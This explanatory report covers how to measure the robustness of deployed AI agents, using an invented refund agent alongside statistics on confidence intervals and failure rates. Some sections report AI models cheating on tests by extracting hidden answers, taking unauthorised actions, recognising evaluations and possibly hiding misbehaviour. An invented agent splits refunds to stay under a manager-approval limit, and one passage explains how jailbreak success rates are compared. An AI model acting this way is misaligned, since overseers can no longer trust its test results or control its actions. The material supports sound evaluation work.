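# Robustness indicators for deployed AI: stress-test failure rates, unanticipated behaviour and accuracy drift

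## What the three indicators measure

A robustness indicator is a number that an organisation tracks to judge whether an AI system in use still performs acceptably. Businesses call such numbers key performance indicators, or KPIs. Three of them cover problems that can appear after a system has passed its first tests: the share of stress tests it fails, how often it does something nobody planned for, and how its accuracy changes over time. A stress test puts the system under harder conditions than ordinary use, such as reworded requests, broken tools or hostile inputs.

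The idea of an indicator comes from ordinary software operations. *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of Google's book on keeping online services running, describes a service level indicator as a "carefully defined quantitative measure". Careful definition matters most, because an error rate means little until someone has written down what counts as an error.

The most familiar measure of an AI system is its average success rate. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied agents, meaning AI systems that act through software tools as well as producing text. They point out that an average does not show whether an agent fails on the same few tasks every time or fails equally often at random, or whether a failure is a formatting slip or a deleted file. They scored reliability separately from accuracy for 15 models released over about two years,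 and found that reliability had improved only a little while accuracy climbed. The reliability gains were moderate in simulated customer service and barely visible on general research tasks.

### The refund agent

This example and its figures are invented. An online shop runs a customer-service agent that can look up orders, check who a customer is and issue refunds. It handles 500,000 sessions a month, each a single customer's conversation from greeting to close, and resolves 92% of them correctly. The other 40,000 go wrong somehow. Many of these failures are minor, such as when the agent misreads a question and the customer phones instead. The shop classes a wrong refund (the wrong amount, or money for an item outside the returns policy) as a moderate failure, and a refund paid to a stranger as a severe one, because the money is hard to get back and the real customer is still without it.

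Wrong refunds are a realistic worry. Rabanser and colleagues tested models on τ-bench, a simulation in which agents change bookings, process cancellations and issue refunds. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models. The test used only 26 airline tasks, and a language model judged the violations, so the ranking of violations is more reliable than any exact rate.

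Whether 92% is good enough depends on who checks the output. A programmer who reads each of a coding assistant's suggestions before using it can catch the errors, but no one reviews the refund agent's decisions before they reach the payment system. Rabanser and colleagues make a similar point: people may be able to live with unpredictable failures on one task in ten when an agent assists them, but not when it acts on its own.

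### What has to stand behind a claim

A shop that reports "92% resolved correctly" is making a claim about reliability. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) holds that such a claim is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, an operating envelope and evidence.

A failure is an outcome or action that a written definition marks as unacceptable, and the operator has to set that definition before anyone starts counting. Pan and colleagues want it to cover how a system works as well as what it produces. If the refund agent skips the identity check and happens to pay the right person, the shop should still record a failure. They also count it as reliable behaviour when a system recognises that it lacks grounds for a decision and passes the case to a human. If justified hand-overs end 3% of the refund agent's sessions and the shop has not counted them towards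 its 92%, including them raises the same agent's score for the same month to 95%.

The operating envelope is the set of users, inputs, tools and conditions that the operator's claim covers. For the refund agent, it might cover customers who write in English about orders from the past year while the payment system is running normally. If the shop opens in Mexico and customers start writing in Spanish, the 92% does not apply to those sessions. Pan and colleagues also include expected hostile conditions in the envelope, so the shop would have to state which kinds of attempted fraud its claim covers.

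In Pan and colleagues' account, evidence combines test results from before release with monitoring and incident analysis afterwards. Old results may no longer apply when the model, the prompt (the standing instructions the model receives), the tools or the documents it consults change, because failures often arise from how these parts interact. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current and a technician follows it, though no single component appears to have failed. If the shop stress-tests its system in May and moves to a newer model in June, it is running a combination that nobody has tested, even if the new model is better on average.

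How much testing to repeat is a matter of judgement. Pan and colleagues ask operators to document every change and retest the parts it affects. With a language model, those parts are hard to predict. Rabanser and colleagues found that models vary substantially in how well they handle even reworded instructions.

### Counting failures

Pan and colleagues write that "without exposure, N(t) is not a rate", where N(t) is the number of failures up to time t. Exposure is the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred, and they suggest measuring it in miles, task-hours or tool calls, depending on the system. Say the shop finds 12 refunds paid to strangers in an ordinary month with 500,000 sessions and 18 in a December with 750,000. The count rises by half, but the rate is 24 per million sessions in both months.

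The rate also depends on whether it is calculated over all sessions or only those in which the agent could have made the mistake. If only one session in five involves a refund, those 12 cases come to 120 per million refund sessions. This rate is more useful for judging how the agent handles money, because an influx of questions about delivery times would lower the rate across all sessions without making refunds any safer.

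Severe failures need a count of their own. Rabanser and colleagues and Pan and colleagues both express risk as a product:

risk = probability of a violation × average severity of a violation

Rabanser and colleagues weight a low-severity violation at 0.25, a medium one at 0.5 and a high one at 1. They keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging it with other qualities would hide rare catastrophes. The risk score itself can also mask serious violations. If the refund agent makes 10,000 wrong refunds (medium severity) and pays 12 strangers (high severity) in a month, its risk score is (10,000 × 0.5 + 12 × 1) / 500,000, or 0.010024. If the payments to strangers double, the score rises to 0.010048, an increase of about a quarter of one per cent. The number of wrong refunds can easily vary by 100 from month to month by chance, which shifts the score about four times as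 much.

There are strong general engineering reasons to record exposure, but for agents this is still mostly a recommendation. Pan and colleagues analyse field data from self-driving cars, and they report that researchers still lack a repository that links agents' failures to the amount of use.

### What each indicator covers

The stress-test failure rate measures how often a system fails when testers expose it to known kinds of problems. It bears on robustness, which NIST, the US standards agency, defines as the ability to maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances. Testers have to choose those circumstances. Rabanser and colleagues chose reworded instructions, failing tools and altered data formats, and left out deliberate attacks. Most of the models they tested scored near the maximum on failing tools and altered formats, but the researchers caution that these tests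 represent only a subset of the changes agents face in practice. A low failure rate on such tests would be evidence that the shop's system can handle timeouts and renamed database fields, but not that it can resist a fraudster with a plausible story.

Unanticipated behaviour is behaviour in use that is not on the operator's list of behaviours expected at release. For example, the shop might discover that its agent has begun to split large refunds into two smaller ones, each just under the sum that needs a manager's approval. No stress test covered this, because nobody had thought of it. The count includes only behaviour that someone notices, and a customer who has received her refund has no reason to report that it was split. The count therefore depends on how hard people look. If the shop doubles the number of reviewers, the count may rise even though the agent behaves as before. The count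 also includes behaviour that isn't a failure, such as answering a Portuguese customer in Portuguese when nobody planned for that.

Accuracy is the share of cases the system gets right. To measure it, an operator needs labels, which are correct answers that someone establishes independently of the system. Accuracy drift is a change in accuracy over time. It differs from input shift, which is a change in the cases that arrive, such as a wave of gift returns in January. Input shift may or may not affect accuracy. NIST advises operators to pair accuracy figures with realistic test sets that represent expected use. This is hard because some cases have no reliable label. For example, often only the customer knows whether a parcel arrived damaged. If the shop checks only sessions with a clear answer, it leaves out these disputes, where the agent may do worst.

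Labels can also be wrong. Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench. When Rabanser and colleagues later dropped these and scored the remaining 26, accuracy improved significantly for all the models, though the models themselves had not changed. Even with correct labels, accuracy doesn't measure the mix of failures. The refund agent could stay at 92% for a year while payments to strangers make up a growing share of the other 8%.

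### Two kinds of limit

An operator interprets a new reading by comparing it with a baseline, an earlier measurement of the same thing. A threshold is a value at which the operator has agreed to act. People use "threshold" for both a limit on harm and a limit on probability, which require different kinds of work.

The tolerance limit is the highest failure rate, or the lowest accuracy, that the responsible people accept. In the guidance for its AI risk framework, NIST tells organisations to define acceptable limits for performance and to say what corrective action they will take when a system goes beyond them. Data can help people set the limit, but they still have to judge what is acceptable. The shop has to decide how many payments to strangers it is willing to take responsibility for, within the law.

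The alarm limit is the value at which a measurement differs from its baseline by more than chance would readily explain. Factories find it with a control chart, which NIST's *What are Control Charts?* describes as having a centre line at the average of the process when it runs normally, with one limit above and one below. A point outside the limits is a reason to look for a cause. The limits are customarily three standard deviations from the centre. A normally distributed measurement would exceed the upper limit by chance about 1.35 times in a thousand, and fall below the lower one equally often. NIST says the exact probability is arbitrary and depends on how many false alarms management is willing to investigate. The custom works less well for rare events. A count that averages 0.8 per period would exceed the upper limit by chance about nine times in a thousand.

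Manufacturers use different names for the two. JMP's *Control Limits in Control Chart Builder* (2026), a statistics package manual, distinguishes control limits, which come from the data, from specification limits, which come from the customer or the design.

For the refund agent, suppose the shop will not accept accuracy below 90%, and its staff check 1,000 randomly chosen sessions a month against a baseline of 92%. The standard deviation of the monthly figure is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 1,000), or about 0.86 percentage points, which puts the lower alarm limit at 89.4%. A monthly figure of 89.8% is then below the tolerance limit but does not set off the alarm. With a sample this small, the shop cannot tell whether the agent has got worse or the sample was unlucky. With 4,000 sessions, the tolerance limit is still 90% but the alarm limit rises to 90.7%. A monthly figure of 90.5% then sets off the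 alarm while accuracy is still tolerable, which gives the shop time to look for the cause.

### The state of practice

It is not known how many operators have worked out either limit, but a US government report gives some indication of where they struggle. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects the difficulties that practitioners describe. It was written at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and NIST published it in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4.

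The report began with 23 papers and a draft set of monitoring categories, followed by three online workshops in April and May 2025: one for federal specialists (33 attendees), one for outside experts (26) and a third with 157 attendees. The report puts total attendance at over 250, but these figures add up to 216. The reading list grew to 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the workshop remarks by theme. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes. The report is a careful record of what people in the field find hard, but it cannot show how common each difficulty is.

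The workshops and the reading produced six categories of monitoring. The right-hand column applies them to the invented shop.

| Category | Question | What the shop might track |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Share of sessions resolved correctly |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Outages in the link to the payment system |
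| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and of high quality? | Whether customers understand a refusal |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Attempts to talk the agent into paying a stranger |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to laws, rules and guidelines? | Refunds that miss a legal deadline |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether some groups of customers meet more refusals |

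Accuracy drift and most stress tests fall under functionality, and stress tests with hostile inputs fall under security. Unanticipated behaviour can fall under any row.

Several of the attendees' complaints match weaknesses in the indicators. Attendees said they lacked good labelled data to measure performance against, and asked how to tell when a model has gone stale. One said that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Unanticipated behaviour has the same problem on a smaller scale, because someone has to notice it before it can be recorded. Another attendee said that in practice people ignore the uncertainty in their monitoring results.

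The report covers thresholds only briefly. Rao and colleagues list performance baselines and thresholds as a gap, their term for an area that is under-explored or gets too little attention. Attendees asked whether anyone had established baselines, and wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction. It is unclear which kind of limit they meant. A deviation from a baseline suggests an alarm limit, while a duty to correct the system suggests a tolerance limit. The passage gives no method for calculating either. Elsewhere in the report, an attendee says it is unclear what the plan is once somebody has found an anomaly.

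## How stress tests are built and scored

In a stress test, testers choose difficult conditions, generate cases that create them, run the system on those cases, apply a failure definition to each result and report the outcome. Decisions at any of these five steps can change the final figure even when the system stays the same.

### Choosing the conditions

Much stress testing of AI is called red teaming, in which people deliberately look for ways to make a system fail. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) that most of this work concentrates on the model and neglects the product and the people around it. For example, if a shop's payment system paid a customer twice because a confirmation arrived late, only a test of the whole system would find the fault, since the refund agent's model might still answer every test message correctly.

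Majumdar and colleagues want testers to ask what the organisation did, or failed to do, that could make the system fail in real use. They also want the people responsible to list what the system must never do. For the shop, that list might include paying a stranger, refunding an order twice and skipping an identity check. Testers can then work backwards from each entry to the conditions that might cause it.

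### Five families of stress

Most stress-test conditions fall into five groups: rewording, changed data formats, tool faults, rare inputs and hostile inputs. The invented cases below all start from the same ordinary request, in which a customer who has proved her identity and returned a $40 kettle within the shop's 30-day limit asks for a refund.

A reworded case changes the customer's words but keeps her meaning and the correct refund, for example "kettle went back to u last wk, wheres my 40". Rabanser and colleagues generated such cases with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which rewrote each task the way people type, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. The results are worth checking by hand, because a paraphrase can make a task easier. In one of their published examples, the original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, but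 one paraphrase names Paris, which leaves the model less to work out.

In a changed-format case, the order database returns the delivery date as "Jan 15, 2026" instead of "2026-01-15", or renames the field that holds the price. Rabanser and colleagues renamed fields, switched times from the 24-hour to the 12-hour clock and wrapped the data in an extra layer of structure. The new format must preserve the original information. If the database switches to "03/04/2026", the date could be in March or April, so an agent that picks the wrong month was missing information as well as dealing with a new format.

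One example of a tool fault is the payment system timing out just after the agent tells it to send the $40. The agent should check whether the money was sent before it tries again, because a second attempt may pay the customer twice. Timeouts made up 30% of the faults that Rabanser and colleagues injected, and server errors another 25%. The rest were rate limits, lost connections and incomplete, garbled or empty responses.

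Rare inputs are legitimate requests that seldom come up. For example, the customer may have paid for the kettle partly with a gift card and partly with a bank card that has since expired. If this happens once in 50,000 sessions, the agent encounters it about ten times a month, but a random sample of 1,000 sessions has only about a 2% chance of including it. Testers therefore have to write such cases themselves, with help from staff who remember unusual requests. Rabanser and colleagues did not test rare inputs.

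In a hostile version of the request, someone who knows the customer's order number presses the agent to skip the identity check. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, describes two sources of hostile cases: attacks found in earlier testing periods, which the company reruns, and new rounds with automated attackers. An operator that uses both should report the results separately, because developers have usually had time to fix the weaknesses behind the old attacks. A falling failure rate on those attacks shows that the repairs hold but gives little information about new ones.

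### Running the cases

Each stressed case needs an unstressed version for comparison, and testers have to run both on the same version of the system. If they compare June's stress results with May's ordinary accuracy, and the model was updated in between, they cannot separate the effect of the stress from the effect of the update.

Running each case once isn't enough either. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times, with the models' randomness setting at zero wherever they could control it. The same agent still often solved a task on one run and failed it on the next. They also used five paraphrases of each task. The number of repeats affects how precisely testers can estimate a failure rate.

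The strength of the stress is easy to misjudge. Rabanser and colleagues set their software to inject a fault into 20% of tool calls. In the code they print, however, the software that injects the fault also retries the call up to three times, with chances of recovery of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent sees a fault only if all three retries fail:

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

That is about 2% of calls, so an agent making ten tool calls in a task would have about a 19% chance of meeting at least one fault. If every injected fault reached it, the chance would be 89%. If the experiments used the code as printed, high scores for fault handling partly reflect a mild test. A team that copies the method should count the faults its agent actually met and report that number alongside the configured fault rate.

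### Deciding what counts as a failure

Rabanser and colleagues used two sets of tasks with simple rules for success. τ-bench, which simulates customer service, compares the database at the end of a task with the correct final state. GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, compares a short answer with an answer key. These rules are quick to apply and leave little room for dispute if the key is right. But the final database would not show that the AI had skipped an identity check, so Rabanser and colleagues also had a language model read the full record of each run.

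Cheating is harder to score. In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A 50% time horizon is the time a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time (eWEEK, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with this model than with any other public model it had tested on the same agent software.

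METR's time horizon estimate for the same model and runs depends on how it scores cheating attempts. Its standard practice is to mark them as failures, which gives 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours.

The estimates differ so much partly because the test has few long tasks. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that only five of the 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI.

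The same question could arise on a smaller scale with the refund agent. Suppose the shop runs 1,000 test cases. The agent solves 900 within the rules, fails 40, and gets the other 60 right by reading the expected refund from a field that a tester left in the order record. The failure rate is 10% if the shop counts these 60 as failures, 4% if it counts them as successes and 4.3% if it discards them. Real orders have no such field, so the shop has no evidence that the agent can work out those 60 refunds. The shop should report the 10% and state how much of it comes from cheating, then remove the field and rerun the 60 cases.

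All of this depends on someone noticing the cheating. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, sets a scope and rules for each of its hacking tasks. It also reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability evaluations it publishes, and to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated undetected in those results. That qualification is necessary because reviewers can't count cheating they missed.

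### Reporting the result

The simplest score is the share of stressed cases that the system failed, but this share depends on the mix of cases. Suppose the shop runs 200 cases from each family, and the agent fails 6 of the reworded ones, 2 with changed formats, 4 with tool faults, 30 with rare inputs and 18 with hostile inputs. The total is 60 failures in 1,000 cases, or 6%. If the shop replaces 100 of the rare-input cases with 100 more changed-format cases, and each family keeps its own failure rate, the total falls to 4.6% even though the agent hasn't improved. Reporting a separate rate for each family avoids this problem.

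Rabanser and colleagues report a robustness ratio, which they calculate separately for rewording, format changes and tool faults:

robustness ratio = accuracy under stress ÷ ordinary accuracy, capped at 1

The division is meant to separate robustness from ability. A model that already fails most tasks is not penalised again for failing the same tasks under stress. This suits researchers studying robustness alone, but it can mislead an operator choosing a system. The agents in this table are invented.

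| Agent | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under stress | Robustness ratio | Failures per 100 stressed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refund agent | 92% | 83% | 0.90 | 17 |
| A cheaper agent | 40% | 38% | 0.95 | 62 |
| The cheapest agent | 20% | 22% | 1.00 | 78 |

The cheapest agent has a perfect ratio even though it fails more than three-quarters of the cases. The refund agent has the worst ratio, but a customer would be far better off with it in every condition.

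Low ordinary accuracy can also hide the damage done by stress. Suppose an agent faces 100 cases, and stress makes it fail 15 that it normally passes. If its ordinary accuracy is 40%, it normally fails 60 cases, and passing 15 of those by chance under stress would bring the ratio of stressed to ordinary accuracy back to 1. An agent with 92% ordinary accuracy normally fails only 8 cases, so even if it passed all of them under stress, its accuracy would drop to 85% and its ratio to 0.92. Testers can reveal the damage by listing the cases that the agent passes in ordinary conditions but fails under stress.

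Chance affects the ratio more when accuracy is low. In a single run of 26 tasks, an agent that solves one fewer under stress has a ratio of 0.96 if it ordinarily solves 24, but 0.80 if it ordinarily solves five. The cap also biases the ratio slightly downward, because it cuts off lucky gains and keeps unlucky losses. An agent unaffected by stress would score slightly below 1 on average.

### What the tests of 15 models found

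Rabanser and colleagues applied this ratio to their 15 models on 165 GAIA tasks and the 26 checked τ-bench tasks. Most models handled tool faults and format changes well, and only rewording produced clear differences between them.

The effect of rewording also depended on the task. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench's customer-service tasks, but the same style of rewording caused pronounced drops for several models on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that rewording matters less in customer-service tasks because only a few sequences of tool calls are valid, and even a clumsy request tends to lead to one of them. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a different web search and build on the mistake. The researchers did not test this explanation separately, but it fits the results on both sets of tasks.

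The shop's agent may still be sensitive to rewording, even though refunds resemble the tasks in τ-bench. Looking up an order leaves the agent few choices, but it has many when deciding whether a customer's account of a damaged parcel falls within the returns policy. The good results for tool faults deserve more caution than the uneven results for rewording, because the agents may have encountered few faults. Rabanser and colleagues also used only one agent program for each set of tasks, and a different program around the same model could produce a different result.

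### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

For hostile inputs, testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge (a person or a program) marks as successful. Researchers routinely use these rates to claim that one system is safer than another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that these claims often lack a sound basis. They say a comparison is meaningful only if the two rates estimate comparable quantities and each does so accurately.

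One published comparison tested two jailbreaks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an older open model from Meta. Jailbreaks are methods of getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse. One method scored 89% and the other 31%. For the higher-scoring method, the researchers generated 392 responses to each harmful request and used a scoring program to choose the most promising. For the other method, they generated one. If a single attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. Much of the gap could therefore come from the number of attempts.

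Chouldechova and colleagues then tested repetition alone by sending harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat. With 50 responses per request and a high randomness setting, at least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study of that model had scored 88%, also with many attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point difference is only approximate, but the jailbreak had little advantage over repeating the request without one.

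The choice of test requests can also make a rate meaningless. In the earlier study, the set of 160 "harmful" requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests about political activities and found one that would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered, seven that were borderline and two that were clearly harmless. Answering a harmless request still counts as a successful attack, which raises the model's attack success rate.

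Judges also make different mistakes on different systems. In a worked example, two systems each have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge classifies about 80% of each system's outputs correctly. The measured rates are still 60% for the first system and 46% for the second, because the judge wrongly flags more of the first system's safe answers. Similarly, Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, had a way of answering safely that automated judges often classed as harmful.

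Chouldechova and colleagues ran their experiments on old models, but the arithmetic applies to any model. They do not object to red teaming that produces no attack success rate. A single successful attack proves that a weakness exists, and fixing it doesn't require knowing how common it is.

Comparisons of current models have similar problems. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI found that GPT-6 Astra completed serious unauthorised actions in 29.2% of simulated runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's own test ranks the two models the other way round. It checks whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Both results may be correct, since the tests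 used different tasks and different definitions of failure. Neither is much guide to how often either model would break a rule in other work, such as issuing refunds.

### Models that recognise tests

A stress test can predict how a system will behave in use only if the system behaves the same way under test. Several evaluations from 2026 cast doubt on whether it does. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the test environment and showed substantial awareness of its situation, but METR gives no rate. Help Net Security reports that AISI considered awareness of the simulation the main limitation of its September results. OpenAI acknowledges in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests can establish.

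Recognising a test could bias a model's result in either direction. The model might follow the rules more carefully because someone seems to be checking, or less carefully because nothing in the simulation is real.

A fall in observed misbehaviour is hard to interpret. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR might be more concerned by a later model that misbehaved much less, since it could have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI then reported that, in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Either better training or better recognition of tests would explain that result. METR holds that settling the question would take deep access to the developer's internal systems, so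 an ordinary evaluation before release cannot do it.

One response is to make tests more like real work, as OpenAI did when it built its simulation from tasks its own staff had set. Another is to check what the model writes for signs that it recognises the test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage. They also tracked unprompted evaluation awareness, where a model shows signs of recognising a test without being asked, and found less of it in a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. This is only partly reassuring, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

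Such signs are useful only while the model writes its reasoning candidly. METR credits OpenAI with not training against that reasoning, because a model penalized for what it writes there has an incentive to hide its intentions. METR also values OpenAI's extensive monitoring of models used internally, which revealed relevant incidents outside formal tests.

Suppose the shop runs 1,000 test sessions, and the refund agent's reasoning mentions a possible test in 200 of them. The agent fails 2 of those sessions (1%) and 40 of the other 800 (5%). The overall failure rate of 4.2% may then understate the rate with real customers. But the sessions that looked artificial may also have been easier. To find out, the shop can run the same cases twice, once with giveaways such as a customer named "Test User 14" and once with realistic names and order histories. A higher failure rate in the realistic version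 would be good evidence that the giveaways had lowered the agent's measured failure rate. If the rates match, the agent may be ignoring the giveaways, or it may recognise both versions as tests.

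## Estimating a failure rate from stress-test results

Suppose the shop runs 1,000 stress tests on its refund agent and the agent fails 10. The measured failure rate is 1%, but another 1,000 cases of the same kind would probably produce a slightly different count. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. The shop wants to know the failure rate in that population, and a confidence interval gives the range of rates that fit the test result reasonably well.

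When tests are independent and each one passes or fails, the shop can calculate an exact binomial 95% interval. For 10 failures in 1,000 tests, the interval is 0.48% to 1.8%. The upper end is the failure rate at which 10 or fewer failures would occur only 2.5% of the time. The lower end is the rate at which 10 or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. If the shop repeated the exercise many times, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

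A quicker method uses the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), the formula also used to set the shop's alarm limit for accuracy. For a measured rate p of 1% and n = 1,000 tests, the standard error is 0.31 percentage points, and 1.96 standard errors either side of 1% gives an interval of 0.38% to 1.62%. Miller recommends this method for large test sets, and it works well for a 92% success rate. It is less suitable for rare failures because it puts the upper end of the interval too low. If none of the tests fail, the interval has zero width.

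Neither interval accounts for grading errors. Many published scores have no interval. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing models, two runs of the same model can differ in score by more than the reported gap between two models.

### When the tests are related

The exact interval is too narrow if the cases resemble one another. Suppose the shop wrote 50 templates, such as a refund request for a parcel that arrived late, and made 20 variants of each by changing the product, the name and the wording. If the agent misunderstands the rule on late parcels, it will probably fail several variants of that template. The within-template correlation, ρ, measures how closely the results for variants of the same template agree. When ρ is 0, a failure on one variant gives no information about the others, and when ρ is 1, all 20 pass or fail together.

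Take ρ = 0.3, and let σ² be the variance of a single test result. The variance of the number of failures in one template is then 20σ² from the individual tests plus 20 × 19 × 0.3σ² from the pairs. Dividing by the 20σ² that independent tests would give produces the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7

where m is the number of variants per template. The effective sample size is 1,000 / 6.7, or about 150, so the shop knows about as much as it would from 150 unrelated tests. Applying the exact method to the equivalent of 1.5 failures in 150 gives an interval of roughly 0.1% to 4%.

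Writing more variants of each template barely increases the effective sample. With 100 variants per template, the shop would run 5,000 tests and have an effective sample of 163. Splitting the same 5,000 tests across 250 templates, with 20 variants each, would raise it to 746.

Published data suggest that a correlation of 0.3 is realistic. Miller examined MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems that each appear in ten languages, and found that the correct standard error was 1.88 times the simple one. Squaring 1.88 gives a design effect of about 3.5, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.28. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the ratio was 3.05, so the test is roughly as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions.

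The shop can also calculate a clustered standard error directly from its results, without assuming a correlation. For each template, it subtracts the number of failures expected at the average rate (here 0.2) from the actual number and squares the difference. It then adds up the 50 squares, takes the square root of the total and divides by 1,000. If the 10 failures come from 10 different templates, the standard error is 0.28 points. If all 10 come from one template, it is 0.99 points. In the second case, an interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of 1% would extend below zero, so the exact method with an effective sample size is safer.

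Running the same case again adds even less than writing a new variant. Miller splits the variance of a score into differences between questions and randomness in the answers to each question, and repeats reduce only the randomness. In his example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, answering each question twice cuts the variance by a third, answering four times cuts it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

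Turning down the model's sampling temperature, the setting that controls the randomness in its answers, can remove that randomness. Miller advises against this unless the tester wants to study the model at the new setting, because the change can bias the score. In his example, a model takes a true/false test on which its chance of a correct answer varies evenly from question to question, between one-third and one. Its true average is two-thirds, but at zero temperature it always gives its more likely answer and scores three-quarters. The shop should therefore test its agent at the setting customers get.

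Testing two versions of the agent on the same cases can make the comparison more precise. Suppose the old version fails 20 of 1,000 independent cases and the new one fails 10 of the same 1,000. Treating the results as two separate samples gives an improvement of 1 percentage point, plus or minus 1.06, which chance could explain. But if the new version fixes 11 of the old failures and fails only one case that the old version passed, Miller's paired method, which uses the difference on each case, narrows the margin to 0.68 points, and chance no longer readily explains the improvement.

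### When nothing fails

A clean test still leaves room for failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of passing n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the upper limit is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the shop can claim a failure rate below 0.3%, which still allows up to 1,500 failures in a month of 500,000 sessions.

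Now suppose the shop wants to show that a new version pays strangers in fewer than 1 in 100,000 sessions, the limit it has already agreed. It needs 3 / 0.00001, or about 300,000 tests without a failure. If the agent fails once, the shop needs about 474,000 tests in total to support the same claim. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 200,000, half the limit, still has only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 tests without a failure.

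Those tests also have to be independent. If the shop generated all 300,000 from its 50 templates, with the same correlation of 0.3, the effective sample would be about 167 and the upper limit about 1.8%. The shop couldn't estimate the correlation from this test, because the results would all be the same. It would have to use earlier tests that did produce failures.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, made the same calculation for self-driving cars. In the United States, human driving led to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

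Other claims take far more driving to support. Estimating a rate to within 20% takes about 96 failures, since (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96, and at the death rate of human drivers, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than people, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, takes 11 billion miles. For the refund agent, measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 to within 20% would take 9.6 million sessions, or about 19 months of the shop's entire traffic.

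These calculations assume that the system and its use stay the same, but an online shop may change its model several times in 19 months. The reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, whom Derek Jones (2025) quotes in the mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, says that Kalra and Paddock make the same assumption. He considers their conclusion right for anyone whose only evidence is accident-free driving.

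A decade of driving has answered some of Kalra and Paddock's questions, but not all. The robotaxi company Waymo reports 220.6 million miles without a human driver up to March 2026. By its own analysis, its cars had 0.71 crashes with an injury per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.91. That rate amounts to well over 100 such crashes, enough for a fairly precise comparison. For deaths, Waymo's mileage would fall short of the 275 million miles needed even if no one had died.

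Waymo's Atlanta results show that zero observed failures can be weak evidence of a low failure rate. Its cars there drove 5.379 million miles without a crash that caused a serious injury or death, which Waymo lists as a 100% reduction. In its June 2026 update, Waymo estimated that a typical human driver would have about 1.2 such crashes over the same distance. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 29% chance of having none. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 0.56 per million miles, more than twice the human benchmark of 0.23. Waymo claims statistical significance in Atlanta for two more common outcomes, airbag deployments and injuries of any kind.

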